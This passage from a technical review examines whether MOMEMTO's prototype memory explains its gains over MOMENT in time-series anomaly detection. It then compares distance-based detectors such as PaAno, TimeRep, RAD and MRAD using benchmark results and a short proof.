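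The model scores every item against $q'$, using the dot product and temperature given in the first section, and keeps the best three. This dot product is the sum of 64 cosine similarities, one per patch, so small differences add up. If the best three items have average similarities of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 across a full window, their shares are about 88%, 10% and 1%, which is close to using a single item.

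**Gated update.** During training, the same kind of gate as in MEMTO mixes some of the new window into the three selected items. The other items do not change. The model does not use domain labels at this stage, so a window of heart recordings may update an item that began as an average of server metrics. As in MEMTO, gradient descent trains the gate's matrices but not the items, so the items' final values depend on the order in which the windows arrived.

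**Attention.** The model then builds a memory-based encoding. For each patch of the input, it takes a weighted average of the patches in a selected item $m_{(k)}$, and it combines the results for the three items according to their shares $w_{(k)}$:

$$\tilde{q} = \sum_{k=1}^{3} w_{(k)}\, \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q'\, m_{(k)}^{\top}}{\sqrt{1024}}\right) m_{(k)}$$

As published, this formula gives all of an item's patches nearly equal weight. The dot product of two unit-length encodings lies between −1 and 1, and the formula divides it by $\sqrt{1024} = 32$, so the largest weight can be only about 6% more than the smallest. If the code follows the formula, every position receives close to a plain average of the item's 64 patches. That would fit the paper's finding that a simpler memory with one averaged encoding per window did almost as well.

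The decoder receives the original encoding and the memory-based encoding concatenated as $[q; \tilde{q}]$, a total of 2,048 numbers per patch. Its two layers turn these back into eight readings. Training minimises only reconstruction error, with no entropy penalty.

At test time, the encoder, decoder and memory items stay fixed. The model still selects three items for each new window and computes the attention, but it saves nothing. If the items kept changing, a fault that lasted for days could alter them until the model treated it as normal. However, with fixed items, the model cannot add a legitimate new setting to the memory either, as in the failure cases described earlier.

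It is unclear whether MOMEMTO normalises each window as MOMENT does, by subtracting the mean and adding it back at the end. Yoon and colleagues' equations include neither step. If MOMEMTO did both, a pump window at 35 degrees would be reconstructed at 35 whatever the memory held, but they show shifted windows reconstructed near the training level. This return towards the training level may therefore depend on how they handle the mean as well as on the memory.

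### The damage to normal data

Normal data also vary, so (3,3) in the triangle example could be the encoding of an unusual but healthy window. A memory limited to two items would distort it by the same 1.41 units.

Yang, Xiang and Zhang (2020) make this objection to MemAE in *Improving Unsupervised Anomaly Localization by Applying Multi-Scale Memories to Autoencoders*. They argue that replacing the encoding with a blend of a few fixed items greatly weakens what the model can represent, so it reconstructs some normal regions badly. Their results on MVTec AD, a set of photographs of manufactured objects and surfaces, support this. A plain autoencoder averaged 0.79 and MemAE 0.76 on a measure of how well the flagged regions overlap the real defects. On tiles, the scores were 0.90 and 0.59.

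Their remedy is a separate memory for each of five image resolutions, which gives the model more combinations to choose from. This raised the average to 0.78, still just below the plain autoencoder, but did not improve the results on tiles. They attribute the weak results on textures to the limited number of memory items.

The size of the pieces a memory stores also affects what the model can reconstruct. In *Divide-and-Assemble*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2021) rebuilt MemAE and varied how much its encoder shrank the image. With 16-fold shrinking, the model failed to restore the defects and some normal regions. With twofold shrinking, it restored both the defects and the normal regions perfectly.

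"Divide-and-Assemble" illustrates this with diagonal stripes as the normal pattern and vertical stripes as the anomaly. A memory of tiny blocks contains only "white" and "blue", which is enough to build stripes in any direction. A memory of very large blocks cannot rebuild a second diagonal pattern that differs slightly from the first. Medium blocks can rebuild both diagonal patterns but not the vertical stripes. The paper's model therefore stores blocks of adjustable size. It scored an AUC-ROC of 0.895 on MVTec AD, although it also uses a second anomaly signal. However, the best block size depends on the anomaly. Without the vertical stripes to test on, nobody could tell that medium blocks were the right size.

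Small reconstruction errors in normal regions can hide a small defect, as Xing and Li (2022) describe in *Visual Anomaly Detection Via Partition Memory Bank Module and Error Estimation*. A model with a memory cannot rebuild normal regions with zero error, and the errors add up across the image. Suppose each image has 65,536 pixels, and the average error on normal pixels ranges from 0.008 in some images to 0.012 in others. The total error for healthy images then ranges from 524 to 786. A scratch that adds 200 to an image at the low end brings its total to only 724, which is still below the total for a healthy image at the high end.

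Xing and Li correct for this by estimating each image's normal level of error from its best-reconstructed pixels and subtracting that from the error at every pixel. In the example, the error would drop to about zero for the healthy images and about 200 for the scratched one. They also divide the encoded image into regions and give each region its own memory, which makes the normal reconstructions more accurate.

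In *Diversity-Measurable Anomaly Detection*, Liu and colleagues show a misshapen but normal 7 with a higher reconstruction error than an abnormal 4. Their model builds a crude reconstruction from only the nearest memory item at each location, which rules out abnormal blends of items. It then estimates how far it must bend this reconstruction to match the input, and the amount of bending counts towards the anomaly score. A slightly slanted 7 needs little bending, while a defect should need a lot. This works only if abnormal inputs need more bending than unusual normal ones, which is an assumption about what may vary, like those discussed earlier.

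*Continuous Memory Representation for Anomaly Detection* arranges its items on a grid and blends only neighbours. On a one-dimensional grid, an encoding that maps to position 3.25 would get three quarters of item 3 and one quarter of item 4. The model can therefore represent normal inputs that fall between stored examples without mixing distant items into something new. A further step copies parts of the input back. If $x$ is the original encoding, $f$ the version from memory and $S$ their similarity, the output is

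$$\hat{x} = S\,x + (1 - S)\,f, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x - \hat{x} = (1 - S)(x - f)$$

Where the two versions closely agree, for example at $S = 0.9$, the error shrinks to a tenth. This removes many false alarms in normal regions, but it would shrink the error of a subtle defect just as much.

MEMTO and MOMEMTO restore the most detail because they give the decoder both the original encoding and the one from memory. This preserves detail in normal data, but it also brings back everything the encoder recorded about a fault. Xing and Li criticise earlier designs of this kind because the original encoding may already be sufficient for reconstruction, making the memory largely redundant. Nothing in MOMEMTO's architecture prevents the decoder from putting zero weight on the memory's half of its input, which would make the model an ordinary autoencoder. MemAE's architecture enforces its limit on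 reconstruction, but any limit in MOMEMTO has to be learned in training. The learned limit seems to work better on the benchmark, since Yoon and colleagues found that a decoder with only the memory-based encoding detected anomalies less well than one with both.

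## Whether the limit on reconstruction explains the gains

MOMEMTO has higher average scores than MOMENT in every comparison that Yoon and colleagues report, but that alone does not show why. Their explanation amounts to an argument in four steps:

1. MOMENT misses anomalies because it reproduces them.
2. The memory holds patterns of normal data from each domain.
3. The decoder has to rely on those patterns when it rebuilds an input.
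4. Reconstruction errors therefore rise more for anomalies than for normal data.

If one of the first three steps is wrong, at least part of the gain must have another cause. Scores below are percentages and, unless stated otherwise, averages over the 350 evaluation series of TSB-AD-U.

### The size of the gain

Yoon and colleagues added the same memory to three pretrained models (MOMENT, UniTS and UP2ME) and to a copy of MOMENT with random starting weights. Like MOMENT, UniTS and UP2ME are time-series foundation models that reconstruct their input in patches. In each row, one model learns from all domains together.

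| Backbone | AUC-PR, no memory | AUC-PR, with memory | AUC-ROC, no memory | AUC-ROC, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOMENT, pretrained | 29.58 | 36.35 | 69.33 | 74.83 |
| MOMENT, random start | 22.44 | 33.63 | 67.35 | 72.17 |
| UP2ME | 26.67 | 33.96 | 67.51 | 72.03 |
| UniTS | 21.96 | 33.99 | 67.10 | 72.24 |

The gain of 6.8 points for pretrained MOMENT is much larger than the variation of about half a point between repeated runs. It shrinks to 4.7 points when each domain has its own model. The memory also helps when data are scarce. With a tenth of the training data, MOMEMTO scored 32.60, which is higher than MOMENT's score with all of it.

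The three weaker backbones score almost five points apart before the memory is added and within 0.4 points of each other afterwards. The memory, or something else added with it, therefore seems to determine most of the final score, and the backbone contributes only a few points.

### Faults that MOMENT copies

The evidence for the first step is strongest for changes of level, which MOMENT copied both in the controlled test and in a benchmark series, and weaker for other anomalies. The anomalies that both models detect are typically sharp spikes, which MOMENT cannot reconstruct. Yoon and colleagues report that the labelled anomalies both models miss usually look like the data around them, so no memory of normal patterns would expose them. They give examples of each case but no counts.

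Changes in level could still account for much of the gain. On OPPORTUNITY, a dataset of human-activity recordings, MOMENT's AUC-PR was 4.80, no better than a random ranking, while MOMEMTO scored 77.17. The benchmark contains 29 series from this dataset, and they could contribute up to six points to the average gain, depending on how many are in the evaluation set.

The normalisation described earlier is a simpler explanation for MOMENT's failure on such data than a powerful decoder. Goswami and colleagues found that this normalisation leaves MOMENT unable to tell vertically shifted series apart.

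Other results suggest that the level is what matters in human-activity data. *LLM-Generated Feature Pools for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Attia El Hili, Tiomoko and Ancourt, 2026) gave a language model plots of normal and anomalous windows and asked it to propose useful statistics. For human activity, it proposed measures of level, such as the mean, median and lower quartile. The paper's own list of ten statistics missed these anomalies, which the paper attributes to the list having no measure of level. Isolation Forest, a 2008 method that looks for values that random splits can easily separate from the rest, scored 92.50 on OPPORTUNITY in the tests by Yoon and colleagues, without using reconstruction or prototypes.

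The memory added 11.2 points to the encoder with random starting weights and 6.8 to the pretrained one, which also casts some doubt on the first step. If the memory mainly corrected over-generalisation from broad pretraining, it should help the pretrained encoder more. It may also be helping the untrained network to rebuild normal data. However, the untrained encoder was weaker and had more room to improve, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

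### What the memory has to contain

According to the second step, the memory works because it holds the normal patterns of each domain. Yoon and colleagues tried several versions that weaken or remove this property. The last column shows how much of the 6.8-point gain over MOMENT each version keeps.

| Version | AUC-PR | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| Full memory, 32 items | 36.35 | 100% |
| One item for all domains | 35.81 | 92% |
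| One averaged encoding per item, without separate patches | 35.54 | 88% |
| Each item learns only from its own domain | 35.16 | 82% |
| Items frozen at their starting values | 34.97 | 80% |
| Tested domain left out of training | 34.51 | 71% |

The single-item version is the hardest to reconcile with the argument. With one item, the model has nothing to select, so a heartbeat, a server log and a share price all receive the same stored item. Yet its result differed from the best in this series of tests (36.26, with sixteen items) by 0.45, which is about as large as the variation between repeated runs of the full model. One item does hold 64 patch encodings, though, so it could in principle store several different patterns.

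In the version closest to the stated idea, each item learns only from its own domain. Although this version is told which domain each test series comes from, it scored 1.2 points below the full version, which ignores domain labels during training. In the full version, most inputs end up using a small group of items, and those items no longer correspond to the domains they started from. Yoon and colleagues interpret them as features of normal data that apply across domains.

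The last row supports that reading. In this leave-one-out test, MOMENT scored 29.68 and MOMEMTO scored 34.51, even though MOMEMTO's memory had never received a window from the tested domain. The separation is imperfect because several domains come from the same source collection. For example, holding out one collection's web-service data leaves its traffic and facility data in training.

General features could improve detection, but they cannot define what is normal for a particular machine. For example, a pattern shared by pumps, hearts and servers does not specify that one particular pump should run at 20 degrees. These results are therefore evidence against the second step as stated, but they do not rule out the weaker claim that some stored summary of normal data helps.

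### How much the decoder relies on the memory

Nothing in MOMEMTO's design forces the decoder to use the stored patterns. Yoon and colleagues tested each of its two inputs alone.

| Input to the decoder | AUC-PR | AUC-ROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original encoding only | 29.58 | 69.33 |
| Memory-based encoding only | 32.58 | 69.54 |
| Both | 36.35 | 74.83 |

Only the version in the middle row has a strict limit, because everything its decoder produces must come from the memory. It beat the version without memory by 3 points of AUC-PR, which is evidence that a limit can help, though its AUC-ROC was practically unchanged. The combination restores the original encoding, which contains whatever the encoder recorded about a fault, yet it scored another 3.8 points of AUC-PR higher, more than doubling the gain. One possible reason is that the strict version rebuilds normal data badly, as MemAE did on tiles.

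The memory-based encoding also probably carries little information about the input, because the published formula gives almost equal weight to each of a stored item's patches. When the memory has only one item, the encoding is almost the same vector $c$ for every input.

A constant input has little to offer a decoder. The first layer multiplies the original encoding $q$ and the memory-based encoding $\tilde{q}$ by weights and adds a constant $b$. If $\tilde{q} = c$, then

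$$W_1 q + W_2 \tilde{q} + b = W_1 q + (W_2 c + b)$$

The bracket is another constant, which the layer could have learned as $b$ without any memory. Yet the single-item version kept 92% of the gain. This may be because the code differs from the formula, because training amplified the tiny differences between mixtures, or because most of the gain comes from something else that changed when the memory was added.

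The formula also suggests a less favourable interpretation of the memory-only result. If all 64 positions receive nearly the same encoding, the decoder can only repeat nearly the same eight readings across the window, and the reconstruction error would mostly measure how far each reading lies from a typical value. The score of 32.58 is close to the 32.97 of Isolation Forest and the 32.60 of a one-class support vector machine, an older method that draws a boundary around the training data. The agreement could be a coincidence, but it makes distance from the training average an obvious baseline to run.

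### Errors on faults and on normal data

If the fourth step is right, the memory should widen the gap between the errors on anomalies and those on normal data, and on average it did. With the memory, the KS statistic rose from 0.42 to 0.47 for UP2ME and from 0.35 to 0.50 for UniTS, and it also rose for MOMENT. Yoon and colleagues' plots of individual domains show that, in most of them, the errors on anomalies tend to rise while those on normal samples stay low.

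Any better detector would widen the gap between errors on normal and anomalous windows, whatever the reason for its improvement. Suppose normal windows have an average error of 2 and faults an average of 3. Raising the error on faults to 6 would double the ratio between them, but so would halving the error on normal windows to 1. Only the first change reflects a limit on reconstruction. Telling the two apart would require publishing the average errors on normal and anomalous points separately, for both models and on the same scale.

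### Other explanations for the gain

The comparison between MOMENT and MOMEMTO may not isolate the effect of the memory. The "original encoding only" version matches MOMENT to the second decimal on both measures, and Yoon and colleagues elsewhere describe the version without memory as equivalent to MOMENT. It is unclear whether that version used MOMEMTO's two-layer decoder or MOMENT's own output layer. If it used MOMENT's output layer, the extra layer in MOMEMTO's decoder could explain some of the gain.

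The model grows only from 385 to 388 million weights, but some of the added weights sit directly before the output, in a decoder that had been deliberately simple. A better decoder could reconstruct normal data more accurately and so cause fewer false alarms. That would raise AUC-PR even if nothing limited how well the model reconstructs faults.

Another possible explanation for the gains is regularisation, which is anything that stops a model from fitting the accidental details of its training data. MOMEMTO's items keep changing during training, so the decoder's second input varies slightly, and the decoder may learn to depend less on fine detail. This can only be a small part of the explanation, because the version with frozen items kept 80% of the gain.

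Normalisation may matter more. If MOMEMTO's code omits it, as its equations do, the model can detect level shifts simply because its encoder receives them. That would fit the result on OPPORTUNITY. *LEAP* (Moya-Mota, Aguilera-Martos et al., 2026) notes a similar weakness in detectors that compare normalised windows, and adds information about the local level to its own detector to correct it. But normalisation can also help. When Park and Kang removed it from PaAno, which measures distances between patches, PaAno's VUS-PR on the same benchmark fell from 53.0 to 45.3.

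A few experiments on the existing code would separate these explanations:

| Experiment | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Give MOMENT the two-layer decoder and no memory | A score near 36 would mean that the decoder explains the gain |
| Switch off window normalisation in MOMENT, or switch it on in MOMEMTO | If the gap closes, the models differed mainly in whether they received the level |
| Replace the memory's output with one trained constant vector | A score near 36 would mean that the stored patterns are unnecessary |
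| Fill the memory with encodings of faults and retrain only the decoder | If the gain survives, it does not depend on the patterns being normal |

The last experiment tests the proposed mechanism most directly. If the memory helps by supplying normal patterns, it should stop helping, or do harm, when it supplies abnormal ones. The memory items would have to stay frozen, or training on normal data would gradually replace their contents.

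### Conflicting measurements of MOMENT

MOMEMTO's VUS-PR is 37.62. Yoon and colleagues measured fine-tuned MOMENT at 30.55 with separate models and 29.89 with a joint one, which makes the gain look large. Park and Kang give 39 for fine-tuned MOMENT on the same 350 series, slightly above MOMEMTO, and 38 for MOMENT without fine-tuning. The two studies ran MOMENT differently:

| | Yoon and colleagues | Park and Kang |
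|---|---|---|
| Weights in MOMENT | 385 million | 110 million |
| Window length | 512 | Best of 64, 128 and 256 |
| AUC-PR, fine-tuned | 30.22 | 30 |
| VUS-PR, fine-tuned | 30.55 | 39 |

The studies agree almost exactly on AUC-PR but differ on VUS-PR, which also gives credit for alarms close to an anomaly. A wider buffer around anomalies would raise VUS-PR, but it should do so for other models too. For TimesNet, a neural network without pretraining, VUS-PR exceeds AUC-PR by about 7 points in one study and 8 in the other. For MOMENT, the difference is 0.3 points in one and 9 in the other. The disagreement therefore more likely comes from how each team ran MOMENT than from how it calculated VUS-PR.

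Model size is not an easy explanation, because the smaller MOMENT scored higher. Neither is fine-tuning, since the smaller model reached 38 without it. Shorter windows might help VUS-PR, but MOMENT's AUC-PR fell from 29.58 to 26.71 when Yoon and colleagues cut its window to 96. They did not publish the VUS-PR for that test. MOMEMTO's AUC-PR fell only to 34.90 with the shorter window, so its advantage over MOMENT does not depend on long windows.

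Whether windows overlap when a model scores a series can also matter. With overlapping windows, the model reconstructs each reading several times in different contexts, and the detector averages the errors. *Disjoint or Overlapping?* finds that this improved every reconstruction model tested, by up to 28% on average, and sometimes changed which model ranked first. A 28% increase would raise MOMENT's score from 30.55 to 39.1, but the match with the reported gain is probably accidental, because the same study reports that the TSB-AD benchmark uses non-overlapping windows, as Yoon and colleagues did for MOMENT.

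Tuning is harder to rule out. Park and Kang used the best settings that the benchmark's creators had found for MOMENT, including the window length, while Yoon and colleagues kept the original model's window of 512. The baselines in Yoon and colleagues' paper show how much such choices can matter. Between the paper's first and revised versions, the AUC-PR of the one-class support vector machine rose from 15.85 to 32.60, while MOMEMTO's stayed at 36.35.

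Attia El Hili and colleagues also list MOMENT at 39, but they copied that figure from the benchmark's public leaderboard rather than measuring it again. The evidence that MOMEMTO improves on MOMENT is therefore fairly good for AUC-PR, where MOMENT scores about 30 in both studies. It is unsettled for VUS-PR, because nobody has added the memory to the version of MOMENT that scores 39.

### Simpler detectors and another memory model

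Sub-PCA, the windowed form of principal component analysis, scored 42 on VUS-PR and 37 on AUC-PR in Park and Kang's tests, compared with 37.62 and 36.35 for MOMEMTO. Yoon and colleagues did not include Sub-PCA in their comparison. The AUC-PR difference is too small to mean much across two studies, and even the larger VUS-PR difference could reflect different settings. Checking this would take little computing time, since Sub-PCA averaged 1.5 seconds per series in Park and Kang's tests, compared with about 44 for fine-tuned MOMENT.

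Even in Yoon and colleagues' own results, Isolation Forest came second on VUS-PR with 36.08, only 1.5 points behind MOMEMTO. Newer detectors score much higher. Attia El Hili and colleagues reached 52.9 with only ten hand-picked statistics per window, although they used labelled tuning series to choose among the statistics in each domain. The best pretrained model on the leaderboard they cite scores 59.

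LEAP, which scored 61.9, addresses the copying problem without a memory of prototypes. Moya-Mota and colleagues share the view that a reconstruction model can copy anomalies because its input is also its target. To prevent direct copying, they hide each patch from the encoder and predict it from the rest of the window. LEAP also scores windows by how far their encodings lie from those of normal windows, so its result does not isolate the benefit of hiding patches.

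These rankings are weak evidence about the mechanism, because a memory could limit MOMENT's reconstructions as intended and MOMENT could still rank below a better detector. MEMTO's result is more informative. MEMTO also stores prototypes of normal data and gives its decoder both encodings, yet Yoon and colleagues measured its AUC-PR at 6.93, barely above the roughly 4.5 expected from random scores. Lack of pretraining cannot be the main reason for this low score, because MOMENT scored 33.63 with random starting weights and MOMEMTO's memory.

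MEMTO may fail for reasons other than its memory. It is designed for data from many sensors, whereas this benchmark has one sensor per series, and Anomaly Transformer, a related design without a memory, did almost as badly at 8.76. The 27-point gap between two models that both store normal patterns must come from other differences, such as how they handle the level of a window, how long their windows are and how they turn errors into scores.

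## Memories that measure distance from known examples

A detector can store encodings of normal data in a memory, encode each new input, and use the distance to the nearest stored encodings as the anomaly score. It has no decoder, so it cannot miss a fault by reconstructing it too accurately, but it can still miss one if the encoder gives the fault almost the same encoding as normal data.

### How PaAno scores a reading

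PaAno, the detector by Park and Kang, works on patches of 96 consecutive readings and starts a new patch at every time step. A small convolutional network $f$ turns each patch into an encoding of 64 numbers. PaAno then sorts the encodings of the training patches into clusters, using a tenth as many clusters as patches, and stores the encoding nearest each cluster's centre in its memory bank.

The score of a new patch $p$ is its average distance to the $k$ nearest items in the bank:

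$$S(p) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}\big(f(p),\, m^{(i)}\big)$$

Here $m^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th nearest item, $k$ is 3, and the distance is one minus the cosine similarity. A patch whose three nearest items are at distances of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 scores 0.03, while one whose nearest items are at 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50 scores 0.45.

The softmax lookup described in the first section would hide most of that difference. With a temperature of 0.3, it would give the three neighbours weights of 34%, 33% and 32% in the first case and 39%, 33% and 28% in the second. PaAno keeps the distances, so a poor match remains visible.

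Each reading belongs to up to 96 overlapping patches, and its final score is the average over all of them.

The approach comes from image inspection. PatchCore, which Roth and colleagues introduced in 2022, stores a small representative subset of the patch encodings from a pretrained image network. In the same year, Sun and colleagues used the distance to the $k$-th nearest training image to detect pictures from classes that a classifier was not trained on.

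### An encoder that may need little training

PaAno trains a new encoder for each series, using only normal data. Its main training objective, the triplet loss, compares a patch $z$ with a copy shifted by one or two time steps, $z^+$, and with the least similar patch in the same training batch, $z^-$:

$$\max\big(0,\ \text{dist}(z, z^+) - \text{dist}(z, z^-) + 0.1\big)$$

The loss is zero once the shifted copy is at least 0.1 closer than the dissimilar patch. During the first 20 of 100 training steps, a second loss also trains the network to recognise whether one patch directly follows another.

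On TSB-AD-U, PaAno reached a VUS-PR of 0.53, compared with 0.42 for Sub-PCA, the next best of 40 detectors. PaAno has about 300,000 weights and took 5.4 seconds per series. The table shows how some design changes affected its scores, in percent.

| Version | VUS-PR | AUC-PR |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PaAno | 53.0 | 46.8 |
| One neighbour instead of three | 53.3 | 47.5 |
| Bank of 1% of patches | 52.9 | 47.2 |
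| Neither training loss | 48.0 | 42.5 |
| No normalisation of patches | 45.3 | 41.8 |
| Patches of 32 readings | 44.4 | 38.6 |

Most surprisingly, the version of PaAno with neither training loss still beat all 39 competing detectors on VUS-PR. PaAno's full objective is the sum of the two losses, so without them the network presumably keeps its random starting weights. Training added five points, less than half of the trained model's lead over Sub-PCA.

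An untrained network can work here because it still gives identical patches identical encodings and tends to give similar patches similar ones. *RandomAD* (Xi and Lin, 2025) bases an entire time-series detector on random kernels, which are untrained filters. Most of PaAno's success on this benchmark therefore seems to come from comparing short, normalised patches with normal examples, which does not require broad pretraining, and much less from what the encoder learns.

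Training mattered more on TSB-AD-M, the multi-sensor half of the benchmark, where it raised PaAno's VUS-PR from 35.6 to 42.6. Without training, PaAno scored about the same as a detector that has no encoder. *Matrix Profile for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) evaluates this detector, which looks for windows whose closest match elsewhere in the series is unusually distant, and Moya-Mota and colleagues list its score as 0.35 (35 on the scale used for PaAno). The two results are only roughly comparable because the detector searches the test series itself instead of a separate bank of normal data.

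### Standings on TSB-AD-U in 2026

Several detectors have since overtaken PaAno. The table combines scores from different papers, so gaps of a point or two mean little.

| Detector | Main source of its anomaly score | VUS-PR |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP | Error in predicting hidden patches, plus distance from normal windows | 61.9 |
| Best pretrained model on the public leaderboard | Varies by model | 59 |
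| PaAno with PAI | Distance, plus information about amplitude | 58 |
| TSPulse | Pretrained model that rebuilds hidden patches | 54 |
| PaAno | Distance | 53.0 |
| Feature pools chosen by a language model | Ten statistics per window | 52.9 |
| Sub-PCA | Classical statistics | 42 |
| MOMEMTO | Reconstruction error with a prototype memory | 37.6 |

Two of the top three named detectors use distance to normal examples. The scores for PaAno with PAI and for TSPulse come from Moya-Mota and colleagues, and the leaderboard score comes from Attia El Hili and colleagues. On the multi-sensor benchmark, Moya-Mota and colleagues found that published detectors with a learned encoder and a bank of normal examples scored between 0.42 and 0.48, while the best deep reconstruction model scored 0.37.

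TSPulse's score shows that reconstruction can be competitive when the model cannot see the patch it has to rebuild. LEAP also hides the patch, and it adds distance from known examples because the two signals catch different faults. Reconstruction can miss a window that is easy to predict from its surroundings but unlike anything in the training data, while distance can miss a brief error in a window whose overall shape is familiar.

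VUS-PR may slightly favour distance-based detectors. PaAno averages over every patch that contains a reading, so a one-point fault raises the scores of up to 95 readings on each side. Some of those readings fall inside the buffer that VUS-PR puts around the anomaly. Sylligardos and colleagues propose a stricter version that adapts the size of this buffer. On one series of web traffic, the stricter version lowered the score of Sub-KNN, a nearest-neighbour detector with no learned encoder, from 0.541 to 0.253. Chronos, which responded sharply at the labelled points, fell only from 0.987 to 0.917.

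Some of PaAno's scores are clearly generous. On two ocean series, its VUS-PR was 0.87 although its AUC-ROC was 0.50, no better than guessing. On eight stock series, the figures were 0.72 and 0.49. These ten series contribute about two of PaAno's 53 points. PaAno still leads the other detectors in its own comparison without the buffer, with an AUC-PR of 0.47 against 0.41 for the next best.

### The same backbone without its decoder

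PaAno avoids the problems of broad pretraining by not using a pretrained model. Han and Lee (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations of Time Series Foundation Models for Anomaly Detection*, test distance as a remedy for over-generalisation more directly, because they kept MOMENT and replaced only its anomaly scoring.

TimeRep leaves MOMENT's weights unchanged and reads encodings from the 16th of the model's 24 layers. It stores the encodings of the normal training data and scores each new input by the distance to its nearest stored encoding. TimeRep was tested on the UCR Anomaly Archive, which contains 250 series with one labelled anomaly each. A detector succeeds on a series if its highest score falls within 100 data points of the anomaly.

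| Detector | Series passed |
|---|---|
| MOMENT, reconstruction error, no fine-tuning | 23.2% |
| MOMENT, reconstruction error, fine-tuned | 32.8% |
| DAMP, nearest match between raw windows | 63.2% |
| TimeVQVAE-AD, trained separately on each series | 66.8% |
| TimeRep with a fixed memory bank | 75.6% |
| TimeRep with an updating memory bank | 77.6% |

MOMENT's pretrained encoder detected anomalies more than three times as well with distances from known examples as with reconstruction errors. This is strong evidence that its encodings contain the information needed to detect many of the anomalies that reconstruction error misses. Both versions use the same encoder, so pretraining on similar data is unlikely to explain the gap.

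Some of TimeRep's lead over other methods may come from tuning. Han and Lee chose the layer and the position of the scored patch by comparing results on the same 250 series. The best position was the middle of the window, so the system must wait for about 256 further readings before scoring the current one. When the fixed-bank version scored the latest patch instead, it passed 70.8% of series, still far more than MOMENT did with reconstruction errors.

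TimeRep and MOMEMTO both add normal examples to MOMENT. MOMEMTO feeds stored patterns to a decoder, which is meant to make the decoder reconstruct faults badly, whereas TimeRep measures how far an input is from its closest match. Nobody has compared the two on the same benchmark.

### Image memories: RAD and MRAD

A pooled memory bank can recreate the problem of broad training. If one bank holds normal encodings from many machines, a fault on one machine may closely match normal behaviour on another. A pump that should run at 20 degrees would look healthy at 35 if the bank also covered a pump that normally runs at 35.

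RAD, the image detector by Zhang and colleagues, reduces this risk by searching in two stages. It uses DINOv3, a pretrained image encoder whose weights it leaves unchanged, and needs no training of its own:

1. It compares an encoding of the whole test image with those of all stored normal images, and keeps the most similar ones (150 for MVTec AD, the set of manufactured objects and surfaces mentioned earlier).
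2. It compares each patch of the test image only with patches from about the same position in those images. The distance to the best match is the patch's score.

RAD repeats the second stage for four layers of the encoder and averages the results, because early layers respond to fine scratches and later ones to larger structural faults. The first stage also cuts the processing time for one image from 294 to 45 milliseconds.

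The table compares RAD with Dinomaly, a leading reconstruction method. AUC-ROC measures how well each method picks out defective images, and AUC-PR measures how well it locates the defective pixels. All scores are percentages.

| Dataset | AUC-ROC, Dinomaly | AUC-ROC, RAD | AUC-PR, Dinomaly | AUC-PR, RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD | 99.6 | 99.6 | 69.3 | 75.6 |
| VisA | 98.7 | 97.5 | 53.2 | 55.3 |
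| Real-IAD | 89.3 | 92.0 | 42.8 | 53.7 |

RAD located defects better on all three datasets but was worse at identifying defective images on VisA. Its advantage was largest when normal examples were scarce. After Zhang and colleagues added transistors as a new category with only two normal images, RAD's AUC-PR for locating defects was 53.7, compared with 33.1 for Dinomaly.

The quality of the encoder limits what such a system can do. RAD located defects best with DINOv3 and worst with encoders pretrained to fill in hidden parts of an image. TimeRep's results suggest that MOMENT is still a reasonable choice for a memory bank, at least with encodings from a middle layer, even though it was also pretrained to fill in hidden parts of its input.

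*MRAD* (Xu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) addresses a harder task, in which the system has no normal examples of the product it is inspecting. Its memory holds labelled encodings of normal and defective regions from other products. For a new patch, the system uses softmax to convert the patch's similarities to all stored items into shares that sum to one. The anomaly score is the total share of the defective items.

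With no training, this method found defective images with an average AUC-ROC of 81.0%, compared with 75.1% for WinCLIP, an earlier training-free method that compares images with text descriptions. On MVTec AD it did worse, scoring 79.0% against WinCLIP's 91.8%. Training two small layers to adjust the similarities raised the average to 92.0%.

MRAD uses a memory bank, but its score does not measure how unfamiliar a patch is. Suppose the bank holds one normal and one defective item. A patch with similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to them gets the same score as a patch with similarities of 0.3 and 0.2, because softmax depends only on the difference. The second patch resembles neither item, but the system still divides 100% between "normal" and "defective", like the classifiers discussed earlier. Adding the distance to the nearest item of either kind would show when a patch is unfamiliar.

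### When faults land close to normal data

Distance-based detection rests on the premise that unfamiliar inputs land far from the stored examples and normal ones land close. Zhang and colleagues prove that the nearest distance is a good score if the encodings have this property. Let $\gamma$ be the set of stored encodings and $d(z)$ the distance from $z$ to the nearest of them. For any two encodings $u$ and $v$,

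$$|d(u) - d(v)| \le \lVert u - v \rVert$$

The score $d(v)$ is the distance from an encoding $v$ to the nearest stored item. By the triangle inequality, the scores of two encodings $u$ and $v$ differ by at most $\lVert u - v \rVert$. A small, harmless change in an encoding can therefore change its score only slightly, whereas a reconstruction model with a high-gain decoder can amplify the change.

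Now take any other score $S$ that is zero for every stored item and changes no faster than the encoding does. If $u$ is the stored item nearest to $z$, then

$$S(z) = S(z) - S(u) \le \lVert z - u \rVert = d(z)$$

No score of this kind can exceed the distance to the nearest stored example, whether the input is anomalous or normal. Using that distance as the score could therefore cause false alarms on new normal inputs, but on MVTec AD their patches were on average only 0.024 from the nearest stored patch.

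The proof takes the encoder's output as given. If the encoder maps a fault exactly onto a stored normal example, then $d(z) = 0$ and every score covered by the theorem is also zero. Adding more examples to the bank does not help, because the encoder has already removed the difference between the fault and the normal example.

PaAno's encoder is trained without any faults, and its triplet loss only arranges normal patches relative to one another. Park and Kang expect faults to land far from the clusters of normal patches, but nothing in the training pushes them there. The loss also trains the encoder to ignore shifts of one or two time steps, which would hide a fault that consists of a slight delay.

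On some data, distance from the bank is a misleading sign of an anomaly. For one sensor in SWaT, the water treatment plant under simulated attack, PaAno's AUC-ROC was 0.195, so a random normal reading scored as more anomalous than a random reading from an attack about 80% of the time. On GHL, a group of 23 multi-sensor series, it was 0.309. Either the faults landed close to the bank or new normal readings landed far from it, and we can't tell which from these averages. PaAno's AUC-ROC averaged 0.67 over two series with measurements from many of SWaT's sensors, which suggests that the single sensor carried too little information about the attacks.

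### Level shifts and normalisation

PaAno cannot distinguish patches that differ only in level or amplitude, a known limitation that its designers chose. Like MOMENT, it normalises its input, in this case each patch separately, so the patches (1, 2, 3) and (101, 102, 103) get the same encoding and the distance between them is zero. A cycle at ten times its usual amplitude also becomes identical to the ordinary cycle.

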